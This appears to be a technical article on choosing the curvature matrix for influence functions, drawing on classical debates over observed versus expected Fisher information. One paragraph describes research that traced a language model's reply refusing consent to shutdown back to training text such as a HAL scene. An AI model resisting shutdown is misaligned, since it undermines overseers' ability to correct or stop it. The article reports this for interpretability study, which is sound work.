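# Empirical Hessian or expected Fisher matrix: which curvature to use in influence functions

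## How an influence function uses curvature

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It comes from statistics, and researchers now apply it to neural networks to trace an output back to the data behind it. The direct way to get the same information is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two models, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation. The influence function instead uses the finished model to calculate the slope of the behaviour of interest, the slope of the training example's loss, and the inverse of a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the model's parameters. The matrix takes much more computation than the slopes, and there are several choices for which matrix to use.

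Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can pull an estimate such as a mean or a regression coefficient. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", which measures how fast the estimate moves when a tiny share of extra data is mixed in at one point. In the 1970s and 80s, Cook and other statisticians built regression diagnostics on similar ideas, on data sets as small as 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to deep networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

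In one case, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misjudged child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

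In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used influence functions to search for the training text that did most to make a language model give a reply in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A reply pieced together from overlapping phrases can look identical to one drawn from stories about machines, and the difference matters to people who study model behaviour.

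### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. The loss $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on training example $z_i$; for a language model it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Training searches for parameters that make the average small:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

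This average is the training loss, and $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters that minimise it.

The gradient $\nabla J$ contains the slope of the training loss with respect to each parameter. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero. The Hessian $H=\nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ is the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. For a model with $D$ parameters, $H$ has $D$ rows and $D$ columns.

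The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue $h_k$. Moving a distance $t$ from $\theta^\star$, where the gradient is zero, along the $k$-th eigenvector changes the training loss by about $\tfrac12 h_k t^2$. The loss therefore rises steeply along directions with large positive eigenvalues and is nearly flat along those with eigenvalues close to zero. If all eigenvalues are positive, the matrix is positive definite and the loss rises in every direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss has no curvature along that eigenvector and $H$ has no inverse. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss falls along that eigenvector, so $\theta^\star$ is not a minimum.

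### From a small weight to a score

The derivation starts by giving one training example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and letting the minimum move:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the original model. With $\epsilon=-1/N$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it, and $\epsilon=+1/N$ adds a second copy. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

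$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Since this holds for every small $\epsilon$, the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must vanish as well:

$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket drops out and the first becomes $H$. Writing $g_m$ for the example's gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ and solving,

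$$\left.\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_m .$$

Removal means $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the parameters move by about $\tfrac1N H^{-1}g_m$. What remains is to translate a shift in parameters into a shift in behaviour. Let $f(\theta)$ be any smooth number that captures the behaviour, most often the loss on a query $z_q$, and let $g_q$ be its gradient at $\theta^\star$. By the chain rule,

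$$f(\theta_{-m})-f(\theta^\star)\approx\frac1N\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m,$$

where $\theta_{-m}$ are the parameters after training without $z_m$. The influence score is this expression without the factor $1/N$:

$$\mathcal I(z_q,z_m)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m .$$

From here on, the behaviour is the query loss unless stated otherwise, and a positive score means that removing the example would raise that loss, so the example was helping. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign. Koh and Liang and the review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) report the derivative for adding weight to the example, which puts a minus sign in front, so a positive number marks a harmful example. Scale also varies. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, and dividing the score by $N$ gives the predicted change. If $H$ were the Hessian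 of the summed loss, the score would already include the factor of $1/N$.

The mean of the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is an example small enough to check by hand. It minimises the average of $\tfrac12(z_i-\theta)^2$. The mean is 4, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the last number is $4-10=-6$. The formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the mean by $-6/5=-1.2$, but the true shift is $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The gap comes entirely from the term $\epsilon\nabla^2L$ that vanished at $\epsilon=0$, because deleting an example also deletes its contribution to the curvature. This matters with five data points but normally not with five million. For logistic regression, a classical formula keeps the term as a correction in the denominator, and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds its attribution method on that formula.

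### What the inverse does to a gradient

Split both gradients into their components along the eigenvectors $v_k$ of the Hessian, and the score becomes a sum:

$$\mathcal I(z_q,z_m)=\sum_k\frac{(g_q^\top v_k)(g_m^\top v_k)}{h_k}.$$

Each direction contributes the product of the two gradients' components along it, divided by the curvature there, so agreement between the gradients counts for little where curvature is high and for a lot where it is low. Koh and Liang describe the curvature matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Along a high-curvature direction, even a small move raises the loss on the rest of the data, so the parameters barely shift when one example is removed. Along a low-curvature direction, the rest of the data hardly constrains the parameters, and removing one example can shift them a long way.

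Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix removes the division by curvature and leaves a plain dot product of gradients. People use this because it takes almost no compute (Sindlinger and colleagues test a version that also divides by the lengths of the gradients), but it can rank examples quite differently than the version with $H$ does. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the query gradient is (1, 1). The last column includes the damping described below.

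| Training gradient | Dot product | Influence score | Score with damping 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| B: (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| C: (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | −4.7 | −0.22 |

Example A matters six times as much as B by the dot product, but B matters more than sixteen times as much as A by the influence score. Example C changes from helpful to harmful because, once curvature is included, its small disagreement with the query along the flat direction outweighs its large agreement along the steep one.

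Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then left the inverse Hessian out of the influence formula. Every training image with the query's label was scored as helpful, and every image with the other label as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and the labels alone determined the sign of each score. When they put the inverse Hessian back, many images with the query's label were scored as harmful.

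### Damping

Dividing by $h_k$ is safe only when every $h_k$ is well above zero, which is seldom true for neural networks. They often have more parameters than the data can determine, which leaves many directions flat, with eigenvalues near zero. Engineers also usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so some eigenvalues can be negative. A tiny eigenvalue makes the score extremely large, and a negative one reverses the sign of that direction's contribution.

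The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, so that $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $H^{-1}$. This adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. If $\lambda$ is larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, the damped matrix is positive definite. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps.

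Damping changes what the score estimates, not just its numerical stability. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2$ to the objective. The penalty has zero slope at $\theta^\star$ and second derivative $\lambda I$, so the derivation above holds with $H$ replaced by $H+\lambda I$. The damped score therefore predicts where the parameters would go if the objective also penalized moving away from the trained model.

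The effect of damping depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the eigenvalues. In the table, a damping of 0.9 cuts B's score by a factor of ten but barely changes A's. Above roughly 1.9, C's score turns positive, so changing $\lambda$ alone can switch C between harmful and helpful. With very heavy damping, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the loss, since adding 0.01 to the Hessian of the average loss is equivalent to adding $0.01N$ to the Hessian of the summed loss.

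In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) compared curvature matrices without damping, because damping can blur the differences between them. They ignored every direction whose eigenvalue was smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value and inverted the matrix in the remaining directions. The drawback is that this leaves out the flattest directions, where an example can have the most effect.

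### Checking a score against retraining

The influence function is derived to estimate the leave-one-out effect, $f(\theta_{-m})-f(\theta^\star)$, which is the change in behaviour when the model is retrained without one example. This effect is the natural standard for checking the estimate, but measuring it requires a separate retraining for each example. Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual changes for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely for the 500 images with the largest scores. For their convolutional network, which had only 2,616 parameters, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86.

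That second test started each retraining from the parameters already found. For a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, the starting point doesn't affect the result. But a neural network trained from scratch can end up at very different parameters, and the influence function, a derivative at one particular $\theta^\star$, contains no information about such jumps. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. Two training runs on identical data also differ because the initial parameters and the order of examples are random, and that difference easily hides the effect of one example among thousands.

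Park and colleagues proposed a measure with a stronger signal, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests influence scores on groups of examples. To compute it, one trains a model on each of many random subsets containing a fixed fraction of the training data, and for each subset sums the influence scores of the examples left out. Under the sign convention above, a larger sum predicts a higher query loss. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the measured losses, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means no relation. (Park and colleagues sum over the examples kept, which gives the same figure once the sign of the behaviour is set to match.) The scores can be summed because the influence function is a first-order approximation, and to first order the effects of several small changes in example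 weights add.

Computing the LDS still requires training many models. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 are needed. Hong and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trained 50 models on each to average out chance variation. That came to 5,000 models for each setting they studied, even though the dataset had only 1,617 images of eight by eight pixels. The LDS also doesn't measure scale, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same LDS. And removing half the training set is a much larger change than the infinitesimal one in the derivation. A good LDS therefore shows that the scores are useful for predicting the results of retraining, which is more than the derivation guarantees, but it does not show that any single score has the right size.

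### A matrix too large to write down

For a network with $D$ parameters, the Hessian has $D^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. Grosse and colleagues' largest model has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many for any computer to store.

The score requires only the inverse applied to a vector, not the inverse itself. A researcher typically has a few queries and a very large number of candidate training examples, so it is more efficient to compute $H^{-1}g_q$ once per query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Nearly all the difficulty lies in computing this inverse-curvature-vector product, and how hard that is depends on which matrix the formula uses.

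The derivation uses the Hessian of the training loss, assuming that training has reached a minimum where that matrix is positive definite. This assumption fails for large networks, so the derivation does not by itself justify using the Hessian for them. Hong and colleagues note that it is then not obvious that a closer approximation to the Hessian should give better attributions. The choice of matrix therefore depends on which one belongs in the formula for a network as trained in practice, and which one is feasible to invert.

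## Observed and expected information in classical statistics

Statisticians faced this choice in a simpler setting decades before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. To compute an error bar for an estimate, they had to choose between two measures of curvature. One was the observed information, an older name for the empirical Hessian of a log-likelihood loss. The other was the expected information, which for several parameters is the expected Fisher matrix. The disagreement over which to use goes back to R. A. Fisher, who developed the method of maximum likelihood in the 1920s.

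With one parameter the definitions are short. A model assigns the data $x$ a probability $p(x\mid\theta)$. With the data fixed and $\theta$ free to vary, this is the likelihood, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$. The slope $\ell'(\theta)$ is the score. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the value at which $\ell$ peaks, so the score is zero there. The two kinds of information are

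$$I_{\text{obs}}=-\ell''(\hat\theta),\qquad I_{\text{exp}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_\theta\!\left[-\ell''(\theta)\right].$$

The observed information is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, computed from the observed data. The expected information averages the curvature at $\theta$ over all the data sets the model could generate at $\theta$, and in practice one evaluates it at $\hat\theta$. If the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood, dividing $I_{\text{obs}}$ by the number of examples gives the matrix $H$ of the previous section.

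The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the more precisely the data determine the parameter. In large samples, $\hat\theta$ is approximately normal around the true value, with variance $1/I_{\text{exp}}$. The ratio of observed to expected information usually approaches 1 as data accumulate, so with enough data, inverting either one gives nearly the same variance.

### A coin decides the sample size

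Suppose we toss a fair coin and take 10 measurements of an unknown quantity $\theta$ if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Each measurement has a normal error with variance 1. The log-likelihood of $n$ such measurements is $-\tfrac12\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2$ plus a constant. Its second derivative is $-n$, so the observed information is $n$, which is 10 or 100 depending on the coin. The expected information also averages over the coin toss, so it is $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot100=55$ however the coin lands.

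Suppose a fair coin decides whether an experimenter takes 10 measurements (heads) or 100 (tails), each with variance 1, and it lands heads. The estimate is the mean of the 10 measurements. It has variance $1/10$, so a 95% confidence interval extends 0.62 on each side. The expected information averages over the two sample sizes, and an interval based on it extends only 0.26 on each side. That interval is too narrow for samples of 10, where it contains the true value about 60% of the time, and too wide for samples of 100, where it does so about 99% of the time. The observed information, unlike the expected information, matches the precision of the sample the experimenter has.

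The example exaggerates the difference, because the gap comes entirely from averaging over the coin flip. If the sample size were treated as fixed, the expected information would also be 10 or 100. In regression, statisticians usually hold the inputs fixed and average only over the responses. Similarly, the expected Fisher matrix of a neural network averages over labels at the actual training inputs. The empirical Hessian and the expected Fisher matrix therefore both depend on which inputs were sampled, and they can differ only through the labels.

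### The case for conditioning

Fisher and others had long preferred the observed information for computing error bars. Efron and Hinkley (1978), in *Assessing the Accuracy of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, set out to justify that preference in terms of how often a procedure is right over repeated samples.

1. Some features of a data set have a distribution that does not depend on $\theta$. Such a feature is an ancillary statistic. In the coin example, the sample size is ancillary.
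2. An ancillary statistic carries no information about $\theta$ by itself, but it can show how precise the estimate is. The conditionality principle, as *Some Examples of Ancillary Statistics* paraphrases it, is to draw conclusions as if the ancillary were fixed at its observed value. The relevant variance is then the variance of $\hat\theta$ among samples with the same ancillary.
3. In many models without any coin, the observed information is itself approximately ancillary. Some samples happen to give a sharp peak and others a flat one, whatever the true $\theta$.
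4. Among samples that share the ancillary, the variance of $\hat\theta$ is close to $1/I_{\text{obs}}$.

The last step is easiest to see in a translation family, where changing $\theta$ slides the whole distribution along the line without altering its shape. The gaps between the observations are ancillary there, because sliding the distribution leaves them alone. Once the gaps are fixed, the only thing still random is where the pattern of points lands, and the log-likelihood curve moves with the pattern. It follows that the error $t=\hat\theta-\theta$, given the gaps, has a density proportional to the likelihood itself:

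$$p(t\mid\text{gaps})\;\propto\;e^{\ell(\hat\theta-t)}\;\approx\;e^{\ell(\hat\theta)}\,e^{-\frac12 I_{\text{obs}}t^2}.$$

The approximation replaces the log-likelihood with a parabola at its peak, which gives a normal curve with variance $1/I_{\text{obs}}$. Geyer (2012) gives an exact version for any number of parameters. If the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, with a random curvature matrix $K$ whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$, then the estimate given $K$ is normal with variance $K^{-1}$.

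A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that extreme values are common. Efron (1998), in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century*, recounts that Fisher used it against statisticians who looked for the shortest interval $\hat\theta\pm c$ with a fixed $c$. Fisher's objection was that $c$ should change from sample to sample with the information in the sample. An observation at distance $u$ from the centre contributes

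$$\frac{2(1-u^2)}{(1+u^2)^2}$$

to the curvature. That is 2 for a point exactly at the centre, zero for a point one unit away, and slightly negative beyond. A sample that happens to bunch up near its centre therefore has a much sharper peak than one that happens to scatter.

Each observation contributes $\tfrac12$ to the expected information on average, so 20 observations have an expected information of 10 and a predicted variance of 0.10. In a simulation, 10,000 samples of that size were sorted into groups by their inverse observed information. The variance of the estimates within a group ranged from about 0.05 to about 0.20 and stayed close to the group's value of $1/I_{\text{obs}}$. The error bar should therefore be about twice as long for the samples with the least observed information as for those with the most, but the expected information gives every sample the same error bar.

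Outside translation families, the support for the observed information is weaker. Efron and Hinkley relied mostly on worked examples there. Some models have no exact ancillary statistic, while others have several that lead to different conclusions. Pedersen's *A Comparison of the Efron-Hinkley Ancillary and the Likelihood Ratio Ancillary* (1981) examined a model in which a quantity based on the likelihood ratio worked better than the ancillary that Efron and Hinkley had used. Skovgaard's *A second-order investigation of asymptotic ancillarity* (1985) established a kind of superiority for the observed information, but also pointed out that the conditional variance depends on the true $\theta$, and that plugging in an estimate adds an error which is not negligible in general. David Cox called the arguments for conditioning "absolutely overwhelming" but still found it hard to turn them into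 definitions and algorithms.

### Different targets, different winners

Lindsay and Li (1997), in *On Second-Order Optimality of the Observed Fisher Information*, found a way to avoid ancillary statistics altogether. They treated the squared error that the estimate actually made, $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$, as an unknown quantity to estimate from the data. Nobody can compute it without knowing $\theta$, but some guesses $T$ come closer on average than others. Their criterion, with $n$ the sample size, is

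$$\mathbb E\!\left[\left(n(\hat\theta-\theta)^2-T\right)^2\right].$$

The best choice of $T$ within a broad class is the inverse of the observed information per observation, up to an error of order $n^{-3/2}$. The class includes the inverse expected information and several other common variance estimates, such as the jackknife and the bootstrap, which recompute the estimate on altered copies of the data.

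Cao and Spall (2010), in *Comparison of Expected and Observed Fisher Information in Variance Calculations*, reached the opposite recommendation with a criterion that looks almost the same:

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\left(n\operatorname{var}(\hat\theta)-T\right)^2\right].$$

Here the target is the variance of $\hat\theta$ over all possible samples, which does not depend on the observed sample. Cao and Spall showed that, under certain conditions, the inverse expected information tends to estimate this variance with less error than the inverse observed information when there is a single parameter. They gave two numerical examples of estimating the variance of a signal observed through noise. The error criterion was 0.0208 for expected information and 0.0269 for observed information in the first example, and 0.0076 and 0.0082 in the second. They called the results preliminary.

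*Relative Performance of Fisher Information in Interval Estimation* (Jiang, 2021) extends this work to confidence intervals for models with several parameters. It measures how much an interval's confidence level changes when the interval's width comes from one of the two information matrices instead of the true variance over all samples. As the sample grows, the mean squared change is no larger with expected information than with observed information. For mixtures of two normal distributions, with 50 or 100 observations, the change was 11% to 28% larger with observed information. In a one-dimensional signal-plus-noise problem with 1,000 observations, the difference was 2% for the variance parameter and zero for the mean.

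Lindsay and Li ran a simulation that shows both outcomes at once. Each observation is a pair of numbers with independent normal errors of variance 1, the mean of the pair lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, and the task is to estimate its angle. The expected information per pair is always 1. The observed information per pair is the distance of the averaged point from the origin, and the farther out that point lies, the better it fixes the angle. They drew 100,000 samples of each size and scored both inverses against both targets (lower is better):

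| Pairs in the sample | Variance over all samples: observed | Variance over all samples: expected | Error actually made: observed | Error actually made: expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.025 | 4.43 | 4.91 |
| 21 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |

The observed information varies from sample to sample. This variation is only noise when the target is a constant, which gives a constant estimate an advantage, but it is slightly useful when the target is the actual error in a particular sample. Even the best method scores only about 2 on that second target, because most of the actual error is unpredictable, and by 50 pairs the observed information is only 1% ahead.

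The two criteria also favour different matrices in the coin example. Over both outcomes of the coin, the variance of the estimate is the average of 0.1 and 0.01, or 0.055. The inverse expected information, $1/55\approx0.018$, differs from this by 0.037. The inverse observed information differs from it by 0.045 whichever way the coin falls, so Cao and Spall's criterion favours the expected information. But for an experimenter with 10 measurements, the variance of the estimate is 0.1, and 0.018 is too small by a factor of more than five. The target that Efron and Hinkley or Lindsay and Li chose is the relevant one for someone interpreting a single data set, while the variance over all samples is relevant to someone choosing a procedure before seeing any data.

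The econometrician Francis Diebold favored the observed information in a blog post, *on superiority of observed information* (2016), writing that Efron and Hinkley's conclusion "holds up" in finite samples. His reasons, given after a conversation with the statistician Per Mykland, mostly concern the likelihood ratio, which compares the likelihood at two parameter values and uses no second derivative. Efron and Hinkley also preferred the likelihood ratio for setting confidence limits. This preference supports using the likelihood of the actual data, but only indirectly supports inverting its curvature.

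### Removing one case from a regression

The statisticians who developed regression diagnostics in the 1980s wanted to know how an estimate changes when one observation is dropped, a question that does not arise in the work described so far. For some models, they also had to choose between the observed and expected information matrices.

Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, approximated the effect of deleting a case without refitting the model. The method starts at the full-data estimate $\hat\beta$ and takes a single Newton step, a jump to the peak of a local parabola, on the log-likelihood of the remaining cases. For logistic regression, with features $x_i$, outcome $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1, and fitted probability $p_i$, the result is

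$$\hat\beta_{-i}\approx\hat\beta-\frac{C^{-1}x_i\,(y_i-p_i)}{1-h_i},\qquad C=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

where $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top C^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage of the case, its share in determining its own fit. This is the formula with a correction in the denominator from which Park and colleagues built TRAK. The outcomes $y_j$ do not appear in $C$, so averaging over them changes nothing, and the observed and expected information are identical.

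Williams (1987) carried single-case deletion over to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression and regression for counts. Such a model forms a weighted sum of the features, $\eta=x^\top\beta$, and a link function connects $\eta$ to the mean $\mu$ of the response. A link is canonical when it makes the log-likelihood of one case take the form $y\eta-b(\eta)$, plus terms without $\beta$, for some function $b$. The response then multiplies $\eta$ and appears nowhere else. Since $\eta$ is linear in $\beta$, the second derivative removes that term entirely, leaving only $b''(\eta)$ times the features. With a canonical link, therefore, the two kinds of information agree for every data set. The canonical link is the log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes and the logarithm for Poisson counts. (In a neural network the outputs are not linear in the parameters, and a residual term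 can separate the two matrices even when the link is canonical.)

With any other link the response usually survives the second derivative. If a Poisson count $y$ has mean $\mu=\eta$, the curvature with respect to $\eta$ is

$$\frac{y}{\mu^2}=\frac1\mu+\frac{y-\mu}{\mu^2}.$$

The expected information keeps only $1/\mu$, because the residual $y-\mu$ averages to zero under the model. The observed information keeps both terms, so an unexpectedly high count adds more curvature than an unexpectedly low one. In the Python library statsmodels, the influence diagnostics for generalized linear models have an option called `observed` that switches between the two matrices.

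A detector with a known background of one count has a mean count of $1+\beta x$, where $x$ is the strength of the source. It records 5 counts at $x=1$ and 2 counts at $x=3$. The maximum likelihood estimate is $\hat\beta=1$, with fitted means of 2 and 4. The observed information is 2.375, the expected information is 2.75, and the score of the count of 5 is 1.5. Giving that count 1% more weight adds 0.015 to the total score at $\hat\beta$. Dividing 0.015 by the observed information predicts that $\hat\beta$ will rise by 0.0063, while dividing by the expected information predicts 0.0055. Refitting the model gives a rise of 0.0063.

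The observed information is exact for an infinitesimal change in a case's weight, but it can be less accurate than the expected information when a case is deleted outright. Suppose a Poisson model with a common mean is fitted to the counts 1, 2, 3 and 10. The estimated mean is 4, and it falls to 2 without the 10. One Newton step from 4 with the observed information of the remaining three counts overshoots to 0, because the 10 supplied most of the log-likelihood's curvature there. A step with their expected information lands exactly on 2.

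The detector example also shows that the classical debate is a limited guide to influence functions. Efron and Hinkley's 1978 result concerns the variance of an estimate across repeated samples that share an ancillary statistic, and it assumes that the model is correct. Reweighting one count in a fixed data set involves no repeated samples. The observed information gives the right answer for this reweighting because it is the derivative of the equation that defines $\hat\beta$, and this holds even if the counts are not Poisson. An argument for using $H$ in influence functions therefore has to rest on that derivative, not on Efron and Hinkley's result. Cao and Spall's comparison of variance estimates likewise does not support using the expected Fisher matrix in influence functions.

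## Four matrices with similar names

The matrices that researchers invert in influence functions include the empirical Hessian $H$ and the expected Fisher matrix $F$, which come from statistics, and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$, which come from research on training neural networks. Despite their different names, $G$ and $F$ are the same matrix for most classifiers. $\tilde F$ is generally not an estimate of $F$, although its name suggests it is.

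### Which labels and which inputs

Each training example consists of an input $x_i$ and an actual label $y_i$. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the token (a word or part of a word) that follows it. The model gives label $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and the loss $L(x,y)$ is minus the logarithm of that probability. With all derivatives taken at the trained parameters $\theta^\star$, the matrices are

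$$H=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla^2L(x_i,y_i),\qquad F=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta^\star)}\!\left[\nabla^2L(x_i,y)\right],$$

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_i g_ig_i^\top,\qquad G=\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top A_iJ_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the loss gradient for example $i$ with its actual label, and the outer product $g_ig_i^\top$ is the matrix of all pairwise products of the entries of $g_i$. In the formula for $G$, $J_i$ contains the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, and $A_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs.

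For the training text "The capital of France is Paris", $H$ uses the second derivatives of the loss on "Paris". $F$ averages the second derivatives of the loss on every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token after "The capital of France is". Both use the same text before the label.

| Matrix | What it averages | Inputs | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $H$ | Second derivatives of the loss | Training set | Actual |
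| $F$ | Second derivatives of the loss | Training set | Drawn from the model |
| $\tilde F$ | Outer products of loss gradients | Training set | Actual |
| $G$ | Second derivatives of the loss, with the network treated as linear | Training set | Actual, though they cancel out for the usual losses |
| Population Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | Source of the data | Source of the data |

The last row, the population Hessian, is a fifth matrix that is easy to confuse with $F$, because both replace the training labels with an average over a distribution. $F$ uses the model's distribution, so anyone with the model and the inputs can compute it. The population Hessian uses the unknown distribution that produced the data, and $H$ estimates this Hessian from $N$ examples. More data brings $H$ closer to the population Hessian at the fitted parameters, but not necessarily closer to $F$. *On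 the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) makes the same distinction, noting that $H$ and $\tilde F$ depend on the data distribution, $F$ depends on the model's, and all three matrices are equal if the two distributions are.

Authors also disagree about whether $F$ should average over the training inputs. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) draws the input as well as the output from a distribution. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, use the observed inputs because the input distribution is usually unknown.

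Papers use these names inconsistently. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, found that authors close to statistics often call $F$ the "empirical Fisher" because it uses a sample of inputs, while machine-learning authors use the term for $\tilde F$. Some papers call $\tilde F$ simply "the Fisher". Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, use "expected Hessian" for $H$, the average over the training set with its actual labels, which statisticians would call observed. Checking a paper's formula to see where the labels come from is safer than relying on the name.

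### Why F has two formulas

Many papers define $F$ as an average of gradient outer products and never mention second derivatives. The two definitions are equivalent, by a short argument that Kunstner and colleagues give and that *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) calls the Fisher identity. Differentiating $L=-\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2L=\frac{\nabla p\,\nabla p^\top}{p^2}-\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}.$$

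Since $\nabla L=-\nabla p/p$, the term with $p^2$ is the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. Now average over labels drawn from the model. Each label has weight $p$, which cancels the $p$ in the denominator of the other term and leaves $\sum_y\nabla^2p$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is the second derivative of a constant, which is zero. Therefore

$$F=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta^\star)}\!\left[\nabla L(x_i,y)\,\nabla L(x_i,y)^\top\right].$$

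This formula also shows that $F$ can't have negative eigenvalues, because no outer product of a vector with itself has any.

The cancellation requires the weights to be the model's own probabilities. With the actual labels it fails, and what remains is the gap between the empirical Hessian and the empirical Fisher:

$$H=\tilde F-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\nabla^2p(y_i\mid x_i)}{p(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

*New Insights and Perspectives on the Natural Gradient Method* (Martens, 2020) studies the Fisher matrix as a substitute for the Hessian in training. The average Hessian over the training labels is $H$, which in general differs from $\tilde F$. Martens warns that $\tilde F$ is easily mistaken for this average because its formula resembles that of $F$, which is also an average Hessian.

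### Splitting the Hessian

Parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs. For a single parameter and a single output $u(\theta)$, the chain rule gives the slope $L'(u)\,u'(\theta)$, and differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{d^2L}{d\theta^2}=L''(u)\,u'(\theta)^2+L'(u)\,u''(\theta).$$

The loss can therefore curve for two reasons. The term with $L''$ comes from the loss function, which may bend even if the output moves in a straight line. The term with $u''$ comes from the network, whose output may itself bend as the parameter moves. With many parameters and several outputs $u_{ik}$ for example $i$, the same calculation gives

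$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_iJ_i^\top A_iJ_i}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2u_{ik}}_{R},\qquad r_{ik}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ik}}.$$

$R$ is the residual term, and $r_{ik}$ is the output error, the rate at which the loss changes with output $k$. $G$ is the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation at $\theta^\star$ and keeping the loss function unchanged. When the loss is convex in the outputs, meaning that it never bends downward, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. But Hong and colleagues point out that $R$ can add positive or negative curvature, so discarding it may remove useful information as well as instability.

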